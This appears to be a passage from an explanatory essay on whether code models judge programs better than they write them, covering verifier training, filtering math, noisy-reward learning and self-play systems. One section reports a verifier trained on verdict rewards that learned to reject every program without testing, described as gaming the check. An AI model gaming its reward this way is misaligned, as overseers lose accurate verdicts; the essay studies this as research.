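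GPT-OSS-120B looks even worse as a judge on easier problems. It averaged 74 points on the nine Silver problems, which make up half of the easy tier, while its verdicts on that tier were right 61% of the time. That is clearly below the score for rejecting every program, because the model accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

### What tools and training added

Arbiter, in the last row of the table, is a version of Qwen3.6 that Deng and colleagues trained as a verifier. Like the other models with tools, it can run code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), but it has no access to the official tests or a reference solution.

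Giving Qwen3.6 tools without the training improved its ability to find bugs more than the accuracy of its verdicts. Across USACO-Judge and the programs from the Universal Online Judge, tools raised the share of wrong programs it could break from 16% to 41%. Its verdicts on USACO-Judge improved only from 65% to 71% correct, with almost no change on the hard tier. After the training, it could break 63% of the wrong programs, and 87% of its verdicts were correct.

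With a sandbox, checking a contest program can be easier than writing one. Contest problems usually demand a fast program, and finding a fast method is often the difficult part. A checker can compare the program's answers with those of a slow solution, because a program that gives wrong answers will often do so on small inputs too. In one case, Arbiter compared a submission with a simple, slow solution on 100,000 random inputs and found no disagreement. It then timed the submission on a large input, checked the boundary cases and correctly accepted it.

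The method depends on the model writing a correct slow solution. When Sinha and colleagues told models to search this way in 2025, about 35% of attempts ended with an input that didn't break the program, mostly because the model's slow solution was wrong.

Arbiter even found bugs in programs that had passed all the official tests. One such program was supposed to construct a list of numbers that satisfied given limits on the minimum and maximum. It used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, although 0 was also a legal minimum. Arbiter found this by reading the code and produced an input that required a list of one number with a minimum of 0. The program reported that no such list existed, but a list containing just 0 would have worked. The mistake resembles the one in the faulty `largest` function, where `best = 0` also gives an ordinary value a special role.

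To reach Arbiter's 84.5% on the hard tier by solving and comparing, a model would have to solve about 53% of the problems. The model Arbiter was developed from averaged 28 points on them. This is the best evidence so far that a model can judge code it couldn't write, but two things weaken it. A solution too slow for the contest can still be used for comparison, so the relevant solve rate s is probably higher than contest scores suggest. Deng and colleagues also don't report how well Arbiter itself solves the problems, and learning to find bugs may have made it better at writing code too.

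### Why rewarding verdicts alone failed

In a diagnostic run, Deng and colleagues trained a verifier the obvious way, by rewarding it whenever its verdict was right. They used reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs, 85% of which were wrong. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's average number of tool uses per program fell from 4.9 to less than one.

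The likely explanation is that the model learned to guess. It could get 85% of the available reward by rejecting every program without testing any, while careful testing took many steps and could add only the remaining 15%. This is a form of gaming the check in which the model being trained was the verifier and the check was its reward.

Arbiter's scoring gave little credit for rejecting a program without evidence. A correct rejection alone earned 0.05 points. The model received another 0.05 if its script ran, 0.10 if the input was legal, 0.75 if the program failed on that input, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Different rules applied to programs that don't compile, since there is no input to find. Rejecting everything without evidence would now earn about 0.04 points per program on average.

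Correct acceptances earned the full 1 point without evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct. A model could therefore still earn points through lucky acceptances, though accepting every program would have earned only 0.15 points per program.

Deng and colleagues also tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a wrong program. On the hard tier, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the true accept rate fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version. Someone who wanted clean training examples and didn't mind discarding good programs might keep it.

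All of these rewards came from official tests and reference solutions. Arbiter therefore shows that a model can learn to judge code from outside checks, which is quite different from a model training itself without them.

### Choosing and repairing programs

Selection puts judging and writing on the same scale, since the result is a share of problems solved. Deng and colleagues had two older models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, write pools of 64 programs per problem. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and from *OJBench* (2025), a set of 232 harder ones. Arbiter reviewed every program separately, and the program with the most acceptances became the answer, with ties broken at random. These are the percentages of problems solved:

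| Writer and problems | Random choice | One review per program | Eight reviews per program | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, OJBench | 28.9 | 43.6 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 74.7 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, OJBench | 37.1 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 62.1 |

The last column shows the pool's coverage, which no verifier can exceed. With eight reviews, Arbiter achieved between 76% and 92% of the possible gain. It accepted 89% of Qwen3-30B's correct programs and 4% of its incorrect ones, compared with 88% and 6% for Qwen3-235B. The best previously published method reached 73.7% in the first row of the table, but with a different pool of programs and a different amount of computation.

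Cost matters if a filter has to review thousands of programs. Deng and colleagues estimated that the text Arbiter generates in one review costs less than half a cent, compared with about 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The verifier in these trials was a newer model than the writers, so the trials don't show a model choosing among its own programs. An experiment on repair comes closer. Arbiter reviewed programs by Qwen3.6, the model it was trained from, and Qwen3.6 revised them up to eight times. When Qwen3.6 received Arbiter's verdict and a written diagnosis after each attempt, and stopped once Arbiter accepted a program, its average score rose from 70 to 96 on the Silver problems, from 52 to 66 on the Gold problems, and from 9.5 to 12.3 on the hardest group. When it revised without feedback, its average scores fell to 52, 39 and 6.

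The small gain on the hardest group has more than one possible cause. Even an accurate verdict can't help much when the writer has no workable idea. In every condition, the researchers also kept any starting program that had already earned full marks, so a false alarm from Arbiter couldn't spoil it.

The diagnosis usually helped the writer more than the failing input did. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses of programs by GPT-OSS-120B and found 83% correct. The most common error was claiming, without an input to prove it, that a program with full marks had a bug.

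The most prominent result is from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students with six problems worth 600 points in total. GPT-OSS-120B's expected score, an average over the possible choices of which candidate programs to submit, was 240 without revision. It rose to 334.6 with feedback from the official judge and to 385.46 with feedback from Arbiter, a 35B verifier. Only the score with Arbiter's feedback was above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12.

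Arbiter can't be more accurate than the official judge, because the official judge's verdicts define the score. But the rules allow 50 submissions per problem, and every official verdict uses one up. With official feedback, GPT-OSS-120B could make only ten starts per problem, with up to five submissions for each. Arbiter's reviews used no submissions, so GPT-OSS-120B could make 50 starts for each program it needed and revise them before submitting anything. Arbiter also explained what was wrong, while the official judge usually gives only a verdict or a score. Deng and colleagues also didn't match the amount of computation used with each kind of feedback. The comparison shows the value of a good verifier that can be consulted without limit when official verdicts are scarce.

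### Where the premise holds

Models at the level of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6 don't judge code better than they write it when they only read a program and give a verdict. Whether GPT-5.5 does is still open. It judges hard contest programs well, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the problems it can solve. If it solves more than about 72% of the problems in the hard tier, it could match its judging score of 90.8% by solving each problem itself and comparing its solution with the program.

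The evidence that models judge code better than they write it is strongest when a model can run code and has been trained, using outside checks, to find failing inputs, as with Arbiter. Even then, the evidence is stronger for finding bugs than for accepting correct programs. To accept a program, a model must find no bug and decide that it searched well enough. On the hard tier, Arbiter rejected a third of the correct programs.

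A model can usefully filter training examples even if it doesn't judge code better than it writes it. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts were no more accurate than always giving the same answer, yet on both tiers it accepted a larger share of the correct programs than of the incorrect ones. Filtering with its verdicts could therefore raise the share of correct programs in a training set, though many incorrect ones would remain.

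The results on code come from short programs, and since 2025 almost entirely from programming contests. A contest problem states exactly what the program must do and often has a slow solution that is easy to write, while most software has neither an exact specification nor such a solution.

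## How could a good checker make a better writer, and where would that stop?

A filter can improve a model's output only by changing the share of programs that are correct, because it writes no code itself. Suppose the 100 programs in the earlier example are all attempts at one problem. The verifier, which accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, would raise the correct share from 30% to 65.9%.

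The rule behind this is simplest in terms of odds, the number of correct programs for each incorrect one. With p for the share of correct programs, t for the true accept rate and f for the false accept rate, the odds are p / (1 − p) before filtering and pt / ((1 − p)f) afterwards. In other words,

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × t/f.

In the example, t/f is 4.5, so filtering raises the odds from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.93 (27 to 14). A verifier that accepted 45% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones would leave the same mix but half as many programs. If t is smaller than f, filtering makes the mix worse.

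Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gain in a way that also covers verifiers that give scores. Let u(x, y) be the quality of answer y to problem x, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and let Q(G) be the average quality of the answers that generator G gives. The verifier V scores each answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. The reweighted generator, written G[V], gives each answer with a probability proportional to G(y | x) × w(V(x, y)). The generation-verification gap is then

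gap(G, V) = Q(G[V]) − Q(G).

Filtering gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and is right three times. Checking its own answers, it accepts two of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% across all five answers to 66.7% among the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

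For a single problem and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the definition works out to

gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f),

which is 35.9 points in the coding example. The gap is zero if no program is correct, if every program is correct, or if the verifier accepts both kinds equally often.

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, even from a perfect verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible there and then averages over problems:

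relative gap = average over x of (Qₓ(G[V]) − Qₓ(G)) / (best possible quality − Qₓ(G)).

The relative gap is 17% in the babysitting example (6.7 of a possible 40 points) and 51% in the coding example (35.9 of a possible 70).

### Why more attempts stop helping

Someone who wants a single program could have the model write several and choose at random among those the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct program after N attempts. If a is the share of all programs that the verifier accepts (41% in the example), the chance is

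(pt/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and the first is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Only the second factor depends on N. These are the percentages for the example, beside the coverage:

| Attempts | Coverage | Chosen program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 65.5 |
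| 100 | nearly 100 | 65.9 |

Ten attempts will almost certainly include a correct program, but a random choice among the programs the checker accepts will still be incorrect about a third of the time. More attempts don't lower that rate, because they add correct and incorrect programs in the same proportion.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this ceiling matters for real code. The researchers used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many bugs. Models wrote programs until one passed the original tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on that program. Programs that passed the original tests failed the hidden ones more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often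 than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

The bugs were ordinary. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the case where a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty for an incorrect program that passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though the scoring didn't penalize extra attempts.

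This result depends on problems differing in difficulty. On the single problem above, more attempts always help if the penalty is below 27/14, or about 1.9 points, because the average reward is then positive. With a larger penalty, it would be best not to try. But suppose some problems are too hard for the model to solve at all. With a false accept rate of 20%, ten attempts at such a problem have an 89% chance of producing an incorrect program that passes. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, so later attempts increasingly add wrong programs for the hard ones.

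A better way of choosing among programs can raise the limit on the success rate. If the verifier gives scores and the highest-scoring program is chosen, then as the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the share of top-scoring programs that are correct. Iyengar notes that this share may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted programs.

Running the verifier several times on each program also helps if its mistakes are independent. A majority of three verdicts would accept 97% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, raising the share of correct programs from 65.9% to 80%. But voting can do harm if the remaining wrong programs are plausible enough for the verifier to accept each of them 70% of the time. A majority vote then accepts 78% of them, a relative increase of 12%, while acceptances of correct programs rise by only 8%, from 90% to 97%. Iyengar proves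 that majority voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language models judging answers met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

### Training on what passes

Selection improves only the program that somebody asked for. A filter-and-train loop is meant to make the gain permanent by changing the model's weights, so that more of the next batch is correct before filtering. If training copied the accepted programs exactly, the model would now be right 65.9% of the time on the same problem. Filtering its new programs would multiply the odds by 4.5 again, to 8.7 to 1, or 89.7% correct. A third round would raise the share to 97.5%.

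This calculation assumes that the verifier judges the surviving incorrect programs afresh in each round, with the same 20% chance of accepting each one. Repeating the filter helps only to the extent that a second verdict could differ from the first. A fixed set of tests would pass the same 14 incorrect and 27 correct programs again, so the share of correct programs would stay at 65.9%.

Most verifiers that are themselves models probably fall between these cases. They may catch a careless mistake on a second look but accept a convincing error as readily as a correct program. Say that 5 of the 70 incorrect programs are convincing errors, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time. To keep the overall false accept rate at 20%, it must accept 14.6% of the other 65. The first round then gives the same result as before, but later rounds don't:

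| | Correct, no convincing errors | Correct, 5 convincing errors | False accept rate with convincing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.0 | 30.0 | 20 |
| After one round | 65.9 | 65.9 | 39 |
| After two rounds | 89.7 | 81.7 | 71 |
| After three rounds | 97.5 | 85.0 | 86 |
| In the limit | 100 | 85.7 | 90 |

The ceiling is 30/35, or 85.7%, because filtering can't change the ratio of 30 correct programs to 5 convincing errors. The verifier accepts any given program as often as it did at the start, but its false accept rate rises because the errors it can catch disappear first. Measuring a verifier once, before training, is therefore a poor way to predict where the loop will stop.

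The relative gap shows the effect of convincing errors earlier than the absolute gap does. Without convincing errors, the absolute gap shrinks from 36 points to 24 and then 8 as the room for improvement shrinks, while the relative gap rises from 51% to 70% and then 76%. With them, the relative gap falls from 51% to 46% and then 18%.

However, the verdicts alone aren't enough to work out the relative gap, because they don't show which programs are correct. At the ceiling, the verifier accepts 90% of the model's programs, the same share it would accept if all of them were correct. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a similar problem in school mathematics. A small model answered questions, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers without seeing the solutions, and a stronger model replaced the answers GPT-4o-mini rejected. The small model then trained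 on the replacements. Throughout the experiment, the verifier's estimate of the share of wrong answers delivered to users stayed at about 3%, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%.

Rajput and colleagues also argue that such a loop can't push the error rate much below the initial share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. They did not observe this floor, because training made the small model worse. They ran the training only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 3% and at least 14% is large.

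*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds the same kind of limit in a more abstract analysis, which models repeated retraining as a statistical estimate. With each round, the estimate depends more on the verifier's knowledge and less on the original data. It converges to what the verifier's filtering favours, which is the truth only if the verifier is unbiased.

### Where the correct attempts come from

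The odds rule applies to each problem separately, so averages can be misleading. The model described earlier solves half of its problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. With the same verifier and no convincing errors, one round raises its success rate on the first half to 87% and leaves the second half at zero, so the average rises only from 30% to 44%. Further rounds can't raise the average above 50%.

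Real models' success rates do vary this much between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, solved problems from one mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage, but Iyengar calculated 61% from its success rate on each problem. It almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model helps only if it does better on the problems the first one fails, and Gemma-7B, another open model, mostly failed on the same ones.

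Checking partial work can relax the requirement. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would complete the whole solution about six times in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier for each step, it could retry each step until it was right and finish after about 33 step attempts on average. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a result of this kind for verifiers that learn to check reasoning step by step. The generator may be weak, but it must have some chance of continuing correctly from any correct beginning. Programs don't always divide into steps that can be checked separately, since whether a line is right may depend on a later one.

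Song and colleagues add that the model improves by at least the gap minus any quality lost when training fails to reproduce the filtered answers. However, a model could reproduce those answers perfectly by memorising them and learn nothing useful for other problems. Training on a repaired `largest` function is worthwhile if the model also stops starting at 0 when it writes code to find the smallest number in a list. If the filter keeps accepting programs that start at 0, training may instead teach the model to make that error in both tasks.

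Higher scores after training don't prove that the model learned this way. In some of Song and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the model had learned to put its answers in the required format. The answers themselves had not improved by that much.

### Learning from noisy scores

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores directly, so false verdicts add noise. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether this noise only slows learning or changes its outcome. They studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the average score for a problem from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the spread of the scores.

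In their mathematical model, the incorrect share b of the attempts changes over training time τ according to

db/dτ = −η × (t − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the scores. The other factors are positive as long as both correct and incorrect attempts occur, so the sign of t − f decides the outcome. If t is larger than f, errors die out completely, however noisy the scores are. If the two are equal, there is no systematic change, and if f is larger, errors take over. The factor b²(1 − b)² is zero when every attempt fails, so learning can't start from there.

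How fast the model learns depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. Late in training, if the verifier never rejects a correct program, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about three times as much training as the model has already had. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct programs, it takes ten times as much.

Filtering and reinforcement learning can therefore call for different verifiers. A very strict verifier might accept 20% of correct programs and 2% of incorrect ones. It would be a better filter than the usual verifier because 81% of the programs it kept would be correct, though it would keep only 7 in 100. But its t − f is only 0.18, compared with 0.7 for the usual verifier. According to the equation, reinforcement learning would start about half as fast with the strict verifier.

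Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with artificially corrupted scores. Accuracy on problems held out from training rose when t was larger than f and fell when it was smaller. This is evidence that the effects of training, both helpful and harmful, carried over to new problems.

The prediction that errors die out is compatible with the 85.7% ceiling because the two calculations make different assumptions. In the model of Rad and colleagues, every incorrect program has the same chance of a false reward, so there are no convincing errors. They note that t and f may drift during training and that the equation then gives only the current direction. In the example with convincing errors, t − f falls from 0.7 to 0.51 and then 0.19 as the false accept rate climbs. It reaches zero at the ceiling, where the equation predicts no further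 learning.

Evidence from naturally weak test suites fits this picture reasonably well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment on models from three families, with the analysis fixed in advance. The suites were too lenient but still accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones. As the theory predicts, training did not increase the share of incorrect programs that earned rewards in any family. The share fell in one family but stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long. Convincing errors could explain this plateau, but so could a decline too slow for the experiment to detect.

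The equations also predict a loss of variety. When a problem has several correct methods of solution, the most common one at the start eventually replaces the others. This does no harm on that problem, but a model with fewer methods may be less likely to find a solution to a harder one.

### Sharpening

When a model is its own verifier, it is unclear where the improvement comes from. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-improvement makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use. In this process, which they call sharpening, training shifts the model towards the answers it rates highest.

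The rating can be any measure that comes from the model alone, such as its verdict when asked to judge. For their theory, Huang and colleagues use the simplest one, the total log-probability the model assigns to an answer. A model can easily compute this for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard because there are so many possible sequences. Choosing the most likely next piece at every step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. In this precise sense, checking is easier than generating, although the model is checking how likely an answer is, not whether it is correct.

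One method Huang and colleagues analyse is a filter-and-train loop, in which the model writes N answers to each question, keeps the likeliest of them and trains on it. The loop succeeds only if the N answers include the likeliest possible one, and if that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, drawing it takes about 1,000 attempts on average. They define a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1 divided by the probability of the likeliest answer. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and computes their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement if the model has a suitable mathematical structure, but it still trains the model towards the answer that the original model rated highest.

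Sharpening therefore helps only if the likeliest answers are also good ones. If a model gives a program containing `best = 0` a higher probability than the same program with `best = numbers[0]`, sharpening will make it write the bug more consistently. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, which covered mathematics, logic and science questions but not code, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Choosing the likeliest of up to 50 answers often beat the usual method of taking the likeliest next piece each time. In some cases, though, accuracy fell as the number of answers grew. Some models were too poor at the task for their probabilities to be informative, and sometimes the likeliest answers were short ones that skipped useful reasoning.

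Training made part of the gain permanent. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved its accuracy by 19% on one set of mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on easier mathematics problems. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on the first set, with a wide margin of error. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Huang and colleagues reported the best version of each model during training.

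Sharpening explains how a model can improve without outside help. This improvement should stop once the model reliably gives the answer it rates highest, because it then has nothing more to learn from its own ratings. Tests written by people don't have this limit, because their results can differ from the model's ratings.

### A ceiling that moves

So far the verifier's judgement of any given program has stayed fixed. If training improves the model's judgement too, the writer can go further. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two equations. Let W be the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, and C the average uncertainty of the answers it selects after checking. Uncertainty here means the negative log-probability that the model gives an answer,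 so lower is better. The equations are

dW/dτ = −αE and dC/dτ = −βE, with E ≈ k(W − C) − b.

E is a driving force that grows with the gap between writer and verifier, α and β say how strongly it improves each of them, and k and b are constants. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its distance from b/k. The gap therefore approaches b/k exponentially, and W and C approach limits of their own. The writer's final level is

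W_final = W₀ − α/(α − β) × (W₀ − C₀ − b/k),

where W₀ and C₀ are the starting values.

The result is easier to interpret when b is zero. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the writer stops at the verifier's starting level. If the verifier improves a third as fast as the writer, the writer improves by one and a half times the original gap, which takes it past the verifier's starting level. The closer β is to α, the more the writer improves.

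The equations predict a limit only if α is larger than β, so that the writer improves faster than the verifier and catches up. If both improved equally fast, the gap would never close, and the equations would predict endless improvement. Sun and colleagues saw the gap narrow in their experiments, so the assumption is reasonable for the models they trained, but the equations don't explain why it should hold for others. Oddly, the equations also predict that of two models with equally good verifiers, the one that starts as the worse writer should end up as the better one, because its larger gap improves both abilities more.

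To test the equations, Sun and colleagues trained small models for ten rounds on answers selected from the models' own output, mostly on mathematics, with one set of simple Python problems. Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty on two mathematics sets. The model's accuracy on the harder set rose from 30% to 45%, but this was measured on the training problems, so it doesn't show how well the gains carried over to new ones.

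The good fit is weaker support than it appears, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten rounds. Training also directly lowers the uncertainty of the selected answers, whether or not they are correct, and the selection rule partly favours answers with low uncertainty. So W would usually be higher than C even if the model had no real skill at judging.

Sun and colleagues also tried using answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, as outside data. On the harder mathematics set, these answers raised final accuracy by about 1 point for Phi-4-mini and 3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with self-improvement alone. On the easier set, they barely changed Phi-4-mini's accuracy and slightly lowered Llama-3.2-3B's. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference.

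### Can a weaker verifier help?

The odds rule requires only that t be larger than f, so a verifier can help a generator that programs much better than the verifier does. For example, if a generator is right 80% of the time, and a weaker verifier accepts 90% of its correct programs and 50% of its incorrect ones, filtering raises the share of correct programs from 80% to 88%.

A checker helps less as the writer improves, because the writer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Rajput and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and varied the size of the model answering school mathematics problems. The false accept rate rose from 12% for a model with 0.5 billion weights to 55% for one with 14 billion, then roughly levelled off. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models are wrong more often. These findings can both be true, because a strong writer makes fewer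 mistakes in the first place. In the example just given, half of the strong writer's incorrect programs pass, but only 12% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 34% for the original writer, with p = 30% and f = 20%.

A verifier can also be too weak to be useful. When Song and colleagues paired a 72-billion-weight writer with smaller verifiers on school mathematics, a 7-billion-weight verifier raised accuracy by about 1 point, while a 0.5-billion-weight one lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The smallest verifier must have favoured wrong answers over right ones. As Song and colleagues point out, someone with a few answers known to be right or wrong could detect this and reverse the weighting. Without such answers, the loop would train the writer on a worse mix of answers than it started with.

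A verifier's size is only a rough guide to how well it works. Based on Arbiter's accept rates for contest programs written by the much larger Qwen3-235B, its acceptance of a program multiplies the odds that the program is correct by almost 15.

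## What happens when a model trains on code that a computer has checked?

A model can learn from outside checks even if it judges code poorly, as long as it writes a correct program some of the time, because the computer picks those programs out. The results also give the model information it lacks. For example, the faulty `largest` function fails a test with an all-negative list, however probable the model finds that function. Coverage still limits what the loop can learn, as do the available practice problems and checks.

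### Puzzles that contain their own check

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models invent the problems as well as solve them. They used programming puzzles, in which the problem is itself a short function that tests an answer. Here is one that a model generated, with its solution:

```python
def f(c: int):
    return c + 50000 == 174653

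def g():
    return 174653 - 50000
```

The puzzle `f` is a complete specification, so any solution `g` for which `f(g())` is true is correct. As with problems in NP, `g` has to produce only one acceptable answer, whereas most programs have to work for every input.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a random selection of puzzles written by people and continues the list with new ones. A program discards any that contain errors or have trivial answers, such as a whole number from −10 to 100.
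2. The model sees five worked examples and makes 128 attempts at each new puzzle.
3. A Python interpreter runs every attempt, with a limit of one second, and keeps up to eight correct solutions per puzzle.
4. The model trains on the puzzles and their solutions.

Haluptzok and colleagues ran this loop twice on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. The first round produced 25,000 examples per model and the second produced a million. They then tested the models on 228 puzzles that people had written. These are the percentages that the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, solved within 100 attempts after training on different data:

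| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| 635 checked solutions to people's puzzles | 10.5 |
| 1 million checked examples from the model itself | 20.6 |
| 1 million unchecked examples from Codex | 21.5 |
| 1 million checked examples from Codex | 38.2 |

GPT-Neo nearly tripled its score after training on its own checked examples. The score is the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. Unchecked examples from Codex, a far stronger OpenAI model, raised the score only slightly more than GPT-Neo's own checked examples did. Checking the Codex examples added another 16.7 points.

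The second round added little to the first, although it used 40 times as many examples. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there because of the cost, and they thought performance might have levelled off. Smaller models invented less varied puzzles than larger ones, which may partly explain the small gain.

### Letting the model set the right problems

The model learns little from problems it always solves and nothing from those it never solves. Two later systems therefore used reinforcement learning to train one model as both a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver. This is called self-play, after the programs that mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves.

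*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives. The proposer writes a new program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that gives a certain output. In a third kind of task, the solver writes a program from a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs. Python tests that program on further pairs the solver hasn't seen, so the solver can't pass by just listing the answers it was given.

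Practice of this kind can teach a model how Python behaves, but not how large software projects work. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes that objection and moves self-play into real repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. The proposer explores a repository, works out how to run its tests and damages the code so that some of them fail. It then deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage. The solver receives the damaged project and has to repair the code, guided only by the tests that the proposer removed or weakened.

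Ordinary programs check that each bug is real. The tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is added. For every file the proposer changed, restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass, which rules out irrelevant changes. The code left by a failed repair can become a new problem, since it contains the kind of mistake the model makes when trying to write good code.

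Both systems reward the proposer most for problems that the solver rarely solves. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − s in Absolute Zero and 1 − 1.8s in Self-play SWE-RL. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the reward is instead 0 in Absolute Zero and −0.8 in Self-play SWE-RL. The solver in Self-play SWE-RL normally makes eight attempts, so the proposer receives 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes once and −0.575 for a bug that it fixes seven times.

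These rewards for difficulty made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and trained only the solver, the average score on coding and mathematics fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Self-play SWE-RL did nearly as well when the proposer's reward depended only on whether a bug was valid. Wei and colleagues suspect that the proposer can't learn much about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy success rate. A supply of new bugs mattered more, since training only on bugs saved from earlier runs gave worse results than continuing to generate new ones.

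### Did it beat training on human data?

In Absolute Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code improved its average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. The best comparable model trained on human-selected coding problems also gained 5 points and effectively tied with it at 61.3%, but had started from a different version of Qwen2.5-7B. Among models that started from the code-specialised version, the best one trained on human-selected problems reached 60.0%.

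The result is impressive mainly because nobody had to write the problems, but it didn't hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B's code score rose from 28.5% to 31.6% with Absolute Zero, but to 33.7% with SimpleRL, which uses problems prepared by people.

The gains in mathematics were larger. The specialised 7B model's score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although this training used only code. Models trained on human-selected coding problems gained less than 1 point in mathematics on average. Part of the difference may come from learning to present answers properly, which Song and colleagues found could raise scores without improving reasoning.

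Zhao and colleagues concluded that larger models benefit more, but their results support this only for mathematics. On code, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points. On tasks like those used in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off.

Self-play SWE-RL provides a better-controlled comparison. Wei and colleagues started both training methods from the same model, an early 32-billion-weight version of Meta's Code World Model, and used the same repositories and settings. The comparison model learned from written problem descriptions and their accompanying tests. Self-play raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The self-play model scored higher than the comparison model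 throughout the run.

Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so a gain of 10.4 points is very unlikely to be chance. The benchmarks also describe problems in ordinary English, which the solver never saw during self-play, so the improvement carried over to a different way of setting tasks. But the run lasted only 150 steps, too short to show whether self-play keeps its lead or just learns faster at first.

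### What people still supplied

Both systems started with models already trained on enormous amounts of human writing and code. "Zero data" in the subtitle of Absolute Zero refers only to the reinforcement learning. People also chose its three kinds of task, wrote the rules for valid problems and provided Python.

Self-play SWE-RL depends on people in a less obvious way. It needs no list of bugs or instructions for running tests, but the test files must already exist in the original repository. The model chooses which tests to run and writes the program that reads the results. If it had invented the tests too, it would have been closer to checking its own work. The original code also guarantees that every bug has a solution.

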